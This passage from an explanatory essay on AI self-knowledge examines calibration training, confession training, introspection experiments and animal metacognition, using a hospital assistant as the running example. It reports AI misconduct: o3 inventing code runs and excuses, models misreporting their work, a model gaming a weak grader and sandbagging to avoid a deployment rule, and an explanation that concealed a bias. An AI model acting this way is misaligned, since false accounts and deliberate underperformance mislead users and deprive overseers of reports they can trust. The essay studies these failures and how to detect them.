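The stated confidence q appears only in the last term, which is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise. The model therefore does best by stating the true probability, whichever answer it gives. The reward is then p², which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right, so it also favors the model's best answer. With the baby's dose, where p is 40%, a stated confidence of 40% earns 0.16 on average, while 90% loses 0.09 on average. Under the ordinary reward, either confidence would earn 0.40 on average.

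Some proper scoring rules would reward deliberately wrong answers here. The logarithmic rule has no upper limit on its penalty. If it replaced the Brier term, an answer honestly given 40% confidence would score about −0.27 on average, while a deliberately absurd answer given 0% confidence would score 0. Whenever the model's best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right, the model would score higher by writing nonsense and giving it 0% confidence. The Brier penalty avoids this problem because it never exceeds 1.

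Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. They tested it on the same kind of question and on six unfamiliar question sets, including trivia, science and math. The table compares RLCR with several ways of getting a confidence score from a model trained with the ordinary reward.

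| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error, unfamiliar tasks | AUROC, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, stated confidence | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, probability of the answer's tokens | 63% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary reward, second model trained as a judge | 63% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
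| RLCR, stated confidence | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the ordinary reward was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had stated 100% confidence every time. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on the trained task with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks, the stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, so a nurse couldn't rely on the stated figure. The RLCR model also gave contradictory answers to the same question with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

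Training with the reward improved calibration more than prompting for reflection did. Prompting alone, which asked the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty, lowered its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 without such reasoning and 0.03 with it. After training on math problems, however, RLCR separated right from wrong answers less well than a second model trained as a judge (AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.78), although it did slightly better than the judge on unfamiliar tasks.

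These results support premise 3 for errors that a model has some sign of. They are less encouraging about confidently held errors, such as the outdated dose, because a proper scoring rule only rewards a model for making the best use of the information it has.

### False accounts of its own actions

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. The paper reports that o3 often claimed to have taken actions it couldn't take. When a user asked for a prime number, o3 gave a number and claimed to have tested it by running Python code, although it had no tool for running code. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 attributed the mistake to a copying error, and later claimed that the real prime was lost because it had closed the program. In another conversation, it claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside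 ChatGPT.

Transluce suggested several causes. One was that training which rewards only correct final answers gives a model no reason to admit that it couldn't do something. Another was that the software deleted o3's earlier reasoning before each new message, so when a user asked how it had arrived at the number, o3 could no longer check. This is a lack of self-knowledge, and keeping the reasoning would fix it. But the deletion can't explain the claim about the laptop, because the deleted reasoning wouldn't have included a laptop either.

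A hospital could prevent most of these false reports without knowing what causes them. The software that runs an agent can log every tool the agent uses. If the agent tells a nurse that it checked the drug reference, a simple program can search the log for that lookup and block the message if it isn't there. The agent can often read the same log, so a false claim about a tool is seldom due to a lack of information.

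Newer models make fewer such claims. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts misleading final reports on coding tasks, including false claims to have completed actions, had access to tools or verified work. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In another test, the models received tasks that would normally require a web search, but the search tool was unavailable. Sol failed to mention this ten times as often. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out its usual instructions against it, so both models should do better in ordinary use. OpenAI also changed several parts of Astra's training, from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, and no evidence links the improvement to better self-knowledge in particular.

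### Training models to confess

OpenAI has also tried rewarding the truthful account separately. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have satisfied, assesses whether the answer satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a test can therefore keep the reward for its answer and earn another for admitting that it cheated.

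Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that a model that has tricked the grader of its answer will usually find it easier to confess honestly than to trick the grader of its confession too. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so that tricking the grader earns more reward on average. Denying the trick in the confession might also work half the time, but the model can instead point to the line of code where it cheated. If the confession's grader accepts this evidence more than half the time, confessing earns more reward on average than denying.

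OpenAI tested the idea by training a model with a weak grader that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words, and the grader became worse at spotting such failures. The same grader scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate during training, until they reported nearly all of the model's failures.

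Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all answers, so the share of misbehavior that went unconfessed is higher. If the model misbehaved in a quarter of its answers, 4.4% of all answers would be about 18% of the bad ones. Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. The main gain was that the model more often admitted outright to breaking an instruction, where it had previously been unsure. Results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. In most of these cases, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explain that it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models.

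According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realized it had made a mistake. This is the best evidence here for a limited version of premise 3. Rewarding honesty can apparently remove many of the false accounts that a model has the information to avoid. The remaining false accounts are mostly due to missing information, and better self-knowledge could help reduce them. For example, even an honest assistant won't confess to opening the wrong patient's record if it didn't notice the mistake.

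A commenter on *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, doubts that confessions will keep working as models improve. If a model claims that its work is fine, checking that claim is as hard as checking the work. The commenter expects confessions to help with blatant cheating by early advanced systems, but much less with systems far more capable than people. The case for confessions rests on the truth being easy to prove, and it is much easier to prove that one cheated than that one didn't. Barak and colleagues concede a related weakness, that a model may answer honestly about everything on the list and never mention a problem nobody thought to ask about.

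A model's explanation of why it made a decision is harder to check than its account of its actions, because no log records its reasons. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations help predict a model's other decisions. In the study, 18 models made and explained decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted what each model would decide in a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The explanations eliminated between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had made the same decision, even when those models were stronger, so the models apparently had some information about themselves that the other models lacked.

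However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next decision wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course and killing four men or swerving and killing four women. It stayed on course, explaining that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Mayne and colleagues found little sign of a general pattern of concealment, although this case looks like an attempt to hide a bias. In predicting people's incomes, the models' explanations were more often misleading about education and occupation than about sex or race. The researchers conclude that the models mostly had trouble putting their reasoning into words, which is a failure of self-knowledge rather than honesty.

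### False claims about knowledge

A model can also make a false report by claiming to know less than it does, though most concern is about overstatement. GPT-5 did this on the dated facts in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*. Qian, Wang and colleagues built that study's benchmark, FinDendro, to test whether analysts in finance can rely on asking a model what it knows. Analysts check a model's forecasting skill by having it "predict" past events. The check is useless if the model already knows what happened, so some analysts ask the model whether it does.

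For each of the 2,226 facts, the model first had to choose the right value from three or four options. A separate question listed every value twice, once with the statement "I know this value" and once as a guess by a model that doesn't know. The accuracy figures below cover 1,340 controlled facts, which exclude numbers a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Random guessing would be right about 27% of the time.

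| Model | Right on controlled facts | Claims to know (all facts) | Right when it claims to know | Right when it says it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

The first two columns cover different sets of facts, which somewhat exaggerates how much GPT-5 understated its knowledge. The study's other figures imply that, out of every 100 controlled facts, GPT-5 claimed to know about 45 and got 43 of those right. It denied knowing the other 55 but got 34 of those right. Its claims to know a fact were therefore very reliable, unlike its denials. The small Qwen model instead claimed to know most of the facts while doing little better than chance.

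GPT-5 did recognize roughly when its knowledge ended. It denied knowing any of the controlled facts from after that date, and got only 33% of them right. For earlier facts, it denied knowing 46% and still got 75% of those right. An analyst who kept only the facts that GPT-5 denied knowing would often mistake memory for forecasting skill. In the hospital, an assistant that underreported its knowledge in the same way would send the pharmacist many questions it could have answered.

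It isn't clear that GPT-5's denials were errors of self-knowledge. GPT-5 understated its knowledge most for share prices, where it chose the right value 59% of the time but claimed to know it only 5% of the time. Someone who can pick Intel's closing price from four options might reasonably deny knowing it to the cent. The format allowed no answer between claiming and denying knowledge. If GPT-5 was only being cautious, it needed a better way to report what it knew, such as stating a probability of 60%.

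GPT-5's claims also depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked it to predict a value, it claimed to know the outcome already 39% of the time. When they told it to answer as it would have on a date before the outcome was known, this fell to 1%, though its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. This is hardly dishonest, because a speaker on that date wouldn't have known the outcome. But since the instruction changed what the model claimed without changing what it knew, an analyst could learn nothing from the claims about what it remembered.

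### What the listener believes

A model can have a useful estimate of whether its answers are right and still fail to convey it in its ordinary explanations to the people who rely on them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a model's answers and explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The model's own probabilities, which participants couldn't see, separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants' estimates reached only 0.59 or 0.60. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

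Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers. An assistant could therefore mislead a nurse with a long explanation in which every sentence is true. Explicit wording did help, because people trusted an answer least when it began with "I am not sure", more when it began with "I am somewhat sure", and most when the wording was "sure".

The researchers then kept only the ratings of answers whose wording matched the model's own confidence. People's confidence in these answers was closer to the models' accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, the researchers calculated this from existing ratings, and nobody had used an assistant that worked this way. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, are also old, and most participants were not experts in the subjects. A pharmacist would recognize some wrong doses however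 the assistant phrased them. But the result matters most for people who can't check the answer themselves, who are often the ones asking.

### Accurate estimates and sincere reports

A report of confidence can fail because the system's estimate is wrong or because the system states something other than its estimate. A report is sincere if it matches the estimate, even if the estimate is wrong. An assistant that is sure the outdated dose is correct, and says so, is sincere but wrong. An assistant that estimates a 40% chance that its dose for the baby is correct, but tells the nurse 90%, has the self-knowledge that premise 3 requires and still misleads the nurse.

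The experiment by Damani and colleagues found such a gap. In the model trained with the ordinary reward, the answer's token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72, but the model's stated confidence did no better than chance. The model had information about its own errors that it didn't report. It was not necessarily hiding this information, since it may not have learned to connect its token probabilities to the percentages it writes. In either case, it needed an incentive to report the information, which the new reward provided.

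RLCR scores the model's stated confidence against the outcome, so it improves the internal estimate and the report together and can't show which one caused the errors. To find out, a developer can read an estimate from the model's internals, for instance with a probe, and compare it with the stated one. If both are wrong about the same questions, the model needs better information about its limits. If the internal estimate is good but the stated one is poor, teaching the model more about its limits won't give the nurse a more accurate answer.

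## Whether estimating one's own correctness requires a self-model

A difficulty estimate can help predict whether an answer is right without any information about the system answering. Predicting correctness is therefore not enough to support premise 4, that a self-model is necessary for good abstention or is the best way to get it. Psychologists have argued over a similar problem for more than twenty years, because some animals decline trials they are likely to get wrong.

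### Animals that decline hard trials

In a typical experiment, a macaque sees two lines on a screen and chooses the longer one. A right choice earns a reward, and a wrong one brings a wait before the next trial. The monkey can also press a symbol that skips straight to the next trial. Most macaques skip more often when the lines are nearly the same length, and some researchers conclude that the monkeys are aware of their own uncertainty.

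The philosopher Peter Carruthers disagrees. Smith and colleagues, who ran many of these experiments, had offered two explanations, that the monkeys had learned to associate certain pictures with skipping or that they were monitoring their own uncertainty. In *Monitoring without metacognition*, Carruthers (2004) proposed a third, in which the monkey does think about its decision, but only in terms of the world. As Carruthers and Williams (2019) describe it in *Comparative Metacognition*, the monkey imagines pressing each symbol, expects that neither will reliably bring a reward, and prefers to skip. Its thought is something like "pressing that one is risky", which is first-order because it is about the world, whereas "I am uncertain which line is longer" is higher-order because it is about the thinker's own mind.

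Carruthers and Williams add that controlling a mental process isn't the same as representing it. Attention controls what an animal perceives, but nobody counts attention as thinking about one's own thinking.

Some of their evidence comes from capuchin monkeys, which at first used the skip option poorly. Researchers took this as a sign that capuchins lack a self-awareness that macaques have. But with two lines to choose from, a guess succeeds half the time. When experimenters offered six choices, so that a guess succeeded less than 20% of the time, capuchins began to skip sensibly too. They seem to have merely been more willing than macaques to take a risk.

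Carruthers and Williams also cite an experiment by Nicholson and colleagues (2019) in which people did a skipping task like the monkeys' and a second task that asked how confident they were. Performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated. Autistic adults skipped as well as other people but were worse at stating their confidence. People who were better at working out what others think were also better at stating their confidence, but not at skipping. Carruthers and Williams conclude that people know their own minds partly by using the skills they use to understand others, and that skipping requires none of this. They concede that skipping and stating confidence could instead be two separate kinds of metacognition.

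The philosopher Joëlle Proust defends such a view. In *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (2019), she distinguishes procedural metacognition, which monitors and controls thinking without representing it as thinking, from conceptual metacognition, which draws on beliefs about oneself and one's abilities. Procedural metacognition relies on cues from the thinking process, such as how quickly an answer comes to mind and how many alternatives compete with it. The brain learns from experience which cues tend to precede success, and the cues then produce a feeling of confidence or doubt that guides the choice.

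Proust cites studies of young children. Three-year-olds can sensibly skip hard trials, and how well they do so is unrelated to whether they understand that people can have false beliefs. In another study, children aged three and a half learned pairs of animals and objects, then rated their memory on a row of smiley faces. Their ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they had forgotten. Yet they looked longer at the high-confidence smileys when they had remembered a pair.

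Both sides therefore accept that an animal can skip at the right times without thinking "I don't know". Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2025), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, describe this as the difference between being uncertain and knowing that one is uncertain. The remaining dispute is partly about whether "metacognition" should include a signal that comes from the animal's own thinking but doesn't represent that thinking as thinking.

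Both views count against the strong version of premise 4. If Carruthers is right, macaques abstain well without a self-model, and if Proust is right, they need only an uncertainty signal, the weakest of the four things researchers call a self-model. Neither account gives a reason to build a registry of abilities or an integrated image of oneself. However, the macaques repeated one kind of task with immediate feedback, so these experiments don't show that such a signal would work for a hospital assistant facing an unfamiliar question.

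The animal debate also suggests a test. According to *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty*, researchers think either kind of metacognition requires the cues behind the behaviour to be private, meaning that they arise inside the animal. Two lines of nearly equal length are a public cue, since anyone watching can see that the trial is hard. Researchers can test language models for private cues directly, by checking whether an outsider can predict a model's errors as well as the model can.

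### Comparing a model with an outsider

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, build this comparison into their definition of introspection. An AI system introspects if it gets information about its internal states by a process that is more reliable than any process available to a third party that requires no more computation. They reject a looser definition on which an accurate report counts as introspection as long as the internal state caused it. That definition would count a person as introspecting if someone took their temperature while they slept and they reported a fever after waking and reading the thermometer. The fever caused their accurate report, but anyone could have read the same thermometer.

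Song and colleagues tested whether four GPT and Gemini models could identify their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Each model wrote a sentence and judged whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. They judged their own temperatures no better than they judged other models' temperatures, and no better than chance. However, knowing its temperature is of little use to a model, so a model that fails this test could still have privileged information about whether its answers are right.

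In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) recorded which questions Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B answered correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects. They then trained each model to predict its own results and the other's. In one version the predictor was given only the question, and in the other it was also given the answer. The table gives the AUROC of each predictor.

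| Predictor | Qwen's results, question only | Llama's results, question only | Qwen's results, answer shown | Llama's results, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.788 |

Qwen was the better predictor in every column, including those for Llama's results. If each model had useful private information, it should have predicted its own results better than the other model did. Xiao and colleagues attribute Qwen's large lead in the last column to its greater general knowledge, which lets it spot more of Llama's wrong answers. Hiding the answer removed this advantage, and the two models then did about equally well.

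Xiao and colleagues emphasize accuracy in the question-only version, where Qwen predicted Llama's results correctly 78.2% of the time and Llama predicted its own correctly 77.6% of the time. These percentages are weak evidence, because Llama got about 78% of the questions right, so always predicting success would have done as well. The AUROCs are more informative. Qwen's AUROC was 0.031 higher than Llama's for predicting Qwen's results but only 0.006 higher for predicting Llama's, a difference that could reflect slight self-knowledge or just noise.

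The researchers found no consistent advantage for self-prediction without training either. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five smaller models. Mistral-7B predicted its own results with an AUROC of 0.633, while Qwen3-8B predicted them with an AUROC of 0.844.

Xiao and colleagues then trained a single copy of Qwen3-8B on the results of eight models, including its own. This generalized predictor was better at predicting Qwen3-8B's results (AUROC 0.867) than a copy trained only on those results (0.835). It also predicted the results of Phi-3-mini, which were not in its training data, better (0.876) than a predictor trained specifically on that model (0.853). In a related experiment, where the predictor was given only the question and the chosen option, removing the model's name from the training data lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of what predicts a model's success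 on this test therefore seems to apply to models in general.

The generalized predictor also improved abstention. Xiao and colleagues used it to decide which of Llama3-70B's answers to give and which to withhold, while keeping errors to 5% of the answers given. The system could give 30% more answers than when it relied on Llama's own confidence, and 10.8% more than with a predictor trained only on Llama's results. Part of this gain comes from fact-checking, because the predictor could see each answer. The source of the gain wouldn't matter to a hospital using the system, but the best way to abstain in this experiment involved no special access to Llama.

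### Why agreement between models hides self-knowledge

These results don't quite show that models lack private information about their own correctness. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so an outsider can predict a model's correctness well by judging how hard a question is. The model's own prediction may still contain extra information that an overall score doesn't show.

Suppose the hospital's assistant and a second model answer the same 100 questions, and two systems predict whether the assistant will get each one right. The outside predictor judges difficulty well, while the self-predictor judges it slightly less well but has some information specific to the assistant.

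| Type of question | Number | Correct outside predictions | Correct self-predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 60 | 57 | 54 |
| Both models wrong | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| Only the assistant right | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Only the second model right | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 86 | 86 |

The two predictors have equal totals, so an ordinary test would find no self-knowledge. On the 80 questions where the models agree, a good judgement of difficulty gives the right prediction for both, so success there doesn't indicate information about the assistant in particular. On the other 20, judging difficulty doesn't help, because it gives the same prediction for both models and only one of them answers correctly. The outside predictor gets 10 of these 20 right, which is chance level, while the self-predictor gets 14.

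Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, applied this reasoning to three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's own hidden states or those of a different model given the same question. They used three sets of factual questions and two of math problems.

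On the full tests, a model's own hidden states gave no consistent advantage. The two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the math problems. Ashuach and colleagues then scored the same probes only on the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the model's own hidden states gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and question set, but in math they gave no advantage.

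This difference makes sense because the facts a model knows depend on what it absorbed from its training text, while a long calculation is long for every model. In the hospital, another model could judge about as well as the assistant whether a dose calculation is likely to go wrong, but it would be worse at judging whether the assistant has learned a particular guideline. The advantage on factual questions was near zero in the early layers and grew from about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving a fact.

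Ashuach and colleagues put the factual advantage at about 5%, a figure that is easy to misread. It is the share of the distance between the best outside probe and a perfect score that the model's own probe makes up:

Gap closed = (own AUROC − outside AUROC) / (1 − outside AUROC)

If the outside probe has an AUROC of 0.50 and the model's own probe has 0.525, the gap closed is 5%. In a later version of the comparison, which added a 32-billion-parameter model, the largest gain averaged over layers was 0.034, for Gemma on trivia. The reported figures imply that Gemma's own probe had an AUROC of about 0.53 on those questions, barely above chance. At the best layer, it was about 0.56. The private information was statistically detectable but would rarely change whether a hospital hands a question over.

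The test also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. A model's hidden states contain signs of whether that model will be right, and on these questions the outside model is right exactly when the target model is wrong. The signs in the outside model's hidden states therefore push its probe towards the wrong prediction, so part of the gap may reflect this disadvantage rather than the target model's self-knowledge. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the same problem arises in math, where the target model's own probe had no advantage.

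On factual questions, the probes seem to rely largely on familiarity. When Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, probes on the resulting hidden states kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance. This resembles the mechanism that Ferrando and colleagues found, in which a familiar name suppresses a refusal. Familiarity varies between models, so it can contain private information, but models trained on similar text share most of it.

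Using a model's own hidden states also takes less compute. An outside probe of the kind in this study requires running every question through a second model, whereas a probe on the assistant uses hidden states that the assistant computes anyway. A self-estimate could therefore be preferable even if it were no more accurate than an outside estimate. This is a reason to use the assistant's hidden states, but not to build a more extensive self-model into it.

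### Information about a state and representation of it

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that introspection requires more than private information. The model must have privileged access, so that nobody can reproduce its report from the input alone. It must also use second-order computation, producing the report by representing something about its own task-related states, such as that its answer came from guessing.

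They explain the second condition by comparing language models to computer programs. Every program uses values in memory, but some can also obtain a description of those values and act on it. A language model likewise always uses its hidden states. When it judges whether a film review is positive, the judgement comes from those states, but nobody calls this introspection. Even a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too large could be accurate without representing anything about itself.

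This is close to Carruthers's argument about monkeys. Suppose the assistant withholds the baby's dose because several doses seem about equally likely. It could be making a second-order judgement that its own answer is a guess, or a first-order judgement that any particular dose is likely to be wrong. The nurse would see the same behaviour in both cases, so, as with the monkeys, the behaviour doesn't show which judgement was made.

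Singh and colleagues re-examined two types of experiment that others had taken as evidence of introspection. In one, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own hidden states. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well. In the other, called concept injection, researchers add a concept to a model's hidden states and test whether the model reports the change. Models often reported tampering when the prompt was merely strange. Singh and colleagues conclude that these experiments fail to show introspection, not that models are incapable of it, and none of their tests concerned correctness.

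Other studies have had more positive results. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and found that they did so better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. Singh and colleagues accept this as privileged access, but point out that a model could succeed by simulating its own response, without representing any of its internal states. Ashuach and colleagues add that the advantage was often limited to simple tasks and didn't consistently carry over to unfamiliar ones. Predicting what one will answer is also different from predicting whether the answer is right. An assistant could correctly predict that it will recommend an outdated dose without knowing that the dose is wrong.

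Singh and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), who trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features of the options. The models then reported those weights accurately, and strong controls made it unlikely that they had inferred them from the input. The models may have drawn on stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing the choice as it happened. That would be weaker evidence of introspection but more encouraging for advocates of a self-model, who want to build something close to stored knowledge of one's own tendencies. The explanations that Mayne and colleagues studied also contained some information about each model that other models lacked. These results make it hard to claim that models have no privileged information about themselves. However, they concern behaviour and the reasons for it, and the advantage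 is much smaller where researchers have tested models' estimates of their own correctness.

### The Delegate Game

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted the skip option from the animal experiments into the Delegate Game. In this game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, aiming to get as many right answers as possible for the team. The model first sees 50 earlier questions and whether the teammate got each one right. It never has to state its confidence, so it can't succeed by imitating how people talk about being unsure.

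Ackerman tested 17 models released between February 2024 and August 2025 on difficult science questions and obscure facts, in both multiple-choice and short-answer form. Each model had already answered every question in an ordinary test. If a model could tell which questions it was likely to get wrong, it should have passed on those more often than on the others.

A model might instead pass on the questions that look hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore used partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related after removing the effect of other factors. These included the topic, the length of the question, the type of answer and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. Where a model's token probabilities were available, Ackerman also included its guess of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

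After these corrections, many models still tended to answer the questions they had got right before and delegate the others. The effect was weak, with no partial correlation above about 0.3, and few models showed it on all four question sets. A second analysis tested whether models delegated more when they had spread their probabilities over several options in the earlier test. The highest correlation in this analysis was nearly 0.5. This is a fairer test of whether a model uses its uncertainty, because it doesn't penalize the model for being confidently wrong.

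Signs of difficulty often predicted a model's decision to delegate at least as well as its own uncertainty did. Models also misused these signs. Nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with better performance by the model. For example, several models tended to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them.

OpenAI's models were reluctant to delegate, even to a very accurate teammate. Claude Opus 4.1, when allowed to explain its choices, sometimes invented a score for itself. On different questions it gave its earlier record as 11 right out of 50, 32 right, and 32 wrong, and it tended to adjust the number to suit its decision.

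A team benefits from the game only if it scores higher than its better member would alone. Of the 17 models, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved this on any question set, gaining 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones. Most of the other models' teams would have scored higher if the more accurate member had answered every question.

A model can succeed at the game without monitoring anything. In the multiple-choice version, it responds with a single letter, which either gives an answer or delegates. When one answer has a very high probability, little probability is left for the delegating letter, so the model can choose to answer without assessing its own confidence. Ackerman tested this explanation by having some models first decide whether to answer and only later give the answer. The effect became smaller but generally remained, so competition between the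 letters explains at most part of it.

Statistical corrections can remove only the signs of difficulty that a researcher thinks to measure. A stronger approach would be to apply Ashuach and colleagues' control and check whether another model's uncertainty predicts the decisions equally well. Until someone makes that comparison, the Delegate Game is good evidence that models act on uncertainty but weaker evidence that the uncertainty is specific to each model.

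### The Second Chance Game

A person with a word on the tip of their tongue is confident of knowing it but can't say it. Confidence in an answer is therefore a different ability from awareness of what the answer will be, and Ackerman designed a second game to test that awareness. In the Second Chance Game, the model is given a question from the earlier test, told that its previous answer was wrong, and asked for a different one. The model can't see its previous answer, so to avoid repeating it, the model has to work out what it would have said.

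Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the message was that the previous response had been lost. The score compares the two:

Score = (rate of change in the game − neutral rate) / (1 − neutral rate)

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game, its score is (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 0.5. A model that predicted its own answers perfectly would change all of them in the game and score 1. Many models scored above zero, and newer and larger ones generally did better. But even the best changed its answers only about half as often as it should have.

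A model could also raise its score by choosing at random, by choosing an option it considers implausible, or by making its choices more erratic. These strategies leave different traces:

- A model that chooses at random should do no better than chance on questions it previously got wrong.
- A model that picks implausible options shouldn't favour the option it ranked second in the earlier test.
- A model that adds noise should spread its probabilities more widely than before.

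Ackerman could check all of this for 12 of the models on multiple-choice questions. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had raised scores on both the science and the factual questions that none of the three strategies explained. The best performers in this game were not the best in the Delegate Game, which supports the idea that anticipating an answer and judging one's confidence in it are separate skills.

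The GPT models' results also have a first-order explanation. A model told that its previous answer was wrong could infer that the most plausible option is incorrect and choose the next most plausible one. It would then avoid its old answer without representing that answer as its own. Ackerman could test this by telling the model that somebody else's answer was wrong. If the model changed its choice just as often, the game would be measuring how the model responds to a hint.

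### Which kinds of self-model current systems have

The evidence is strongest for an uncertainty signal that affects behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues changed whether models refused to answer by altering such a signal directly, and the Delegate Game shows that models can use their uncertainty to make an unfamiliar kind of choice. Models also contain correctness estimates, or at least information from which a probe can make them, but these are partly estimates of difficulty. The philosopher Daria Zakharova similarly objects in *Missing the Subject* that models' reports about themselves rest on information that would equally support a judgement about another system. This claim is too strong for factual questions, where Ashuach and colleagues found a small private component, but it describes the math results well.

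None of these experiments shows that a model forms a competence record on its own. Xiao and colleagues' generalized predictor learns from past results, but researchers collected and supplied those results. The models in Barkan and colleagues' contract game could likewise see their past successes and failures. There is even less evidence that models have a general representation of themselves as systems with certain abilities. The Second Chance Game comes closest, but it tests whether a model can anticipate one answer, and no model did so reliably. The newest model in the study dates from August 2025, so current models may do better.

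The strong version of premise 4 is therefore false for any self-model larger than an uncertainty signal. It holds for the signal itself only if we ignore outside predictors, which can decide when a system should abstain without the system representing anything about itself. The weak version depends on whether a larger self-model would do better than these simpler methods. A good judgement of difficulty is enough for questions that models get right or wrong together, which were about four in five of the factual questions Ashuach and colleagues used. A larger self-model would have to be useful enough on the remaining questions to justify building it.

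## How an explicit model of competence is built and what it adds

Engineers were building explicit self-models into robots years before ChatGPT. Robots are well suited to studying the benefits of self-models because designers decide exactly what a robot stores about itself and can compare it with a robot that stores less.

### A robot that models its own body

Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, described a starfish-shaped robot that works out its own body structure. The Engineer's *The conscious robot* explains that the robot begins with no information about how its parts fit together. It makes a few small movements, measures how its body tilts, and generates several candidate models that could explain the measurements. According to The Future of Things' *Self Modeling Robot*, it then performs the movement on which the candidates' predictions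 disagree most, because that movement is the most useful for ruling out wrong candidates. After several rounds, it uses the best model to plan how to walk. If a part breaks, the robot can revise the model and plan a new gait.

The self-model's main benefit was fewer physical trials. Bongard explained in Scientific American that earlier robots might have needed hundreds of thousands of movements to recover from damage, and that a planetary rover making that many could damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

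This robot stores a description of its body but no success rates. It can use the description to calculate whether a gait should work, even if it has never tried that gait. The description is close to the integrated image of itself that Dehaene and colleagues wanted their car to have.

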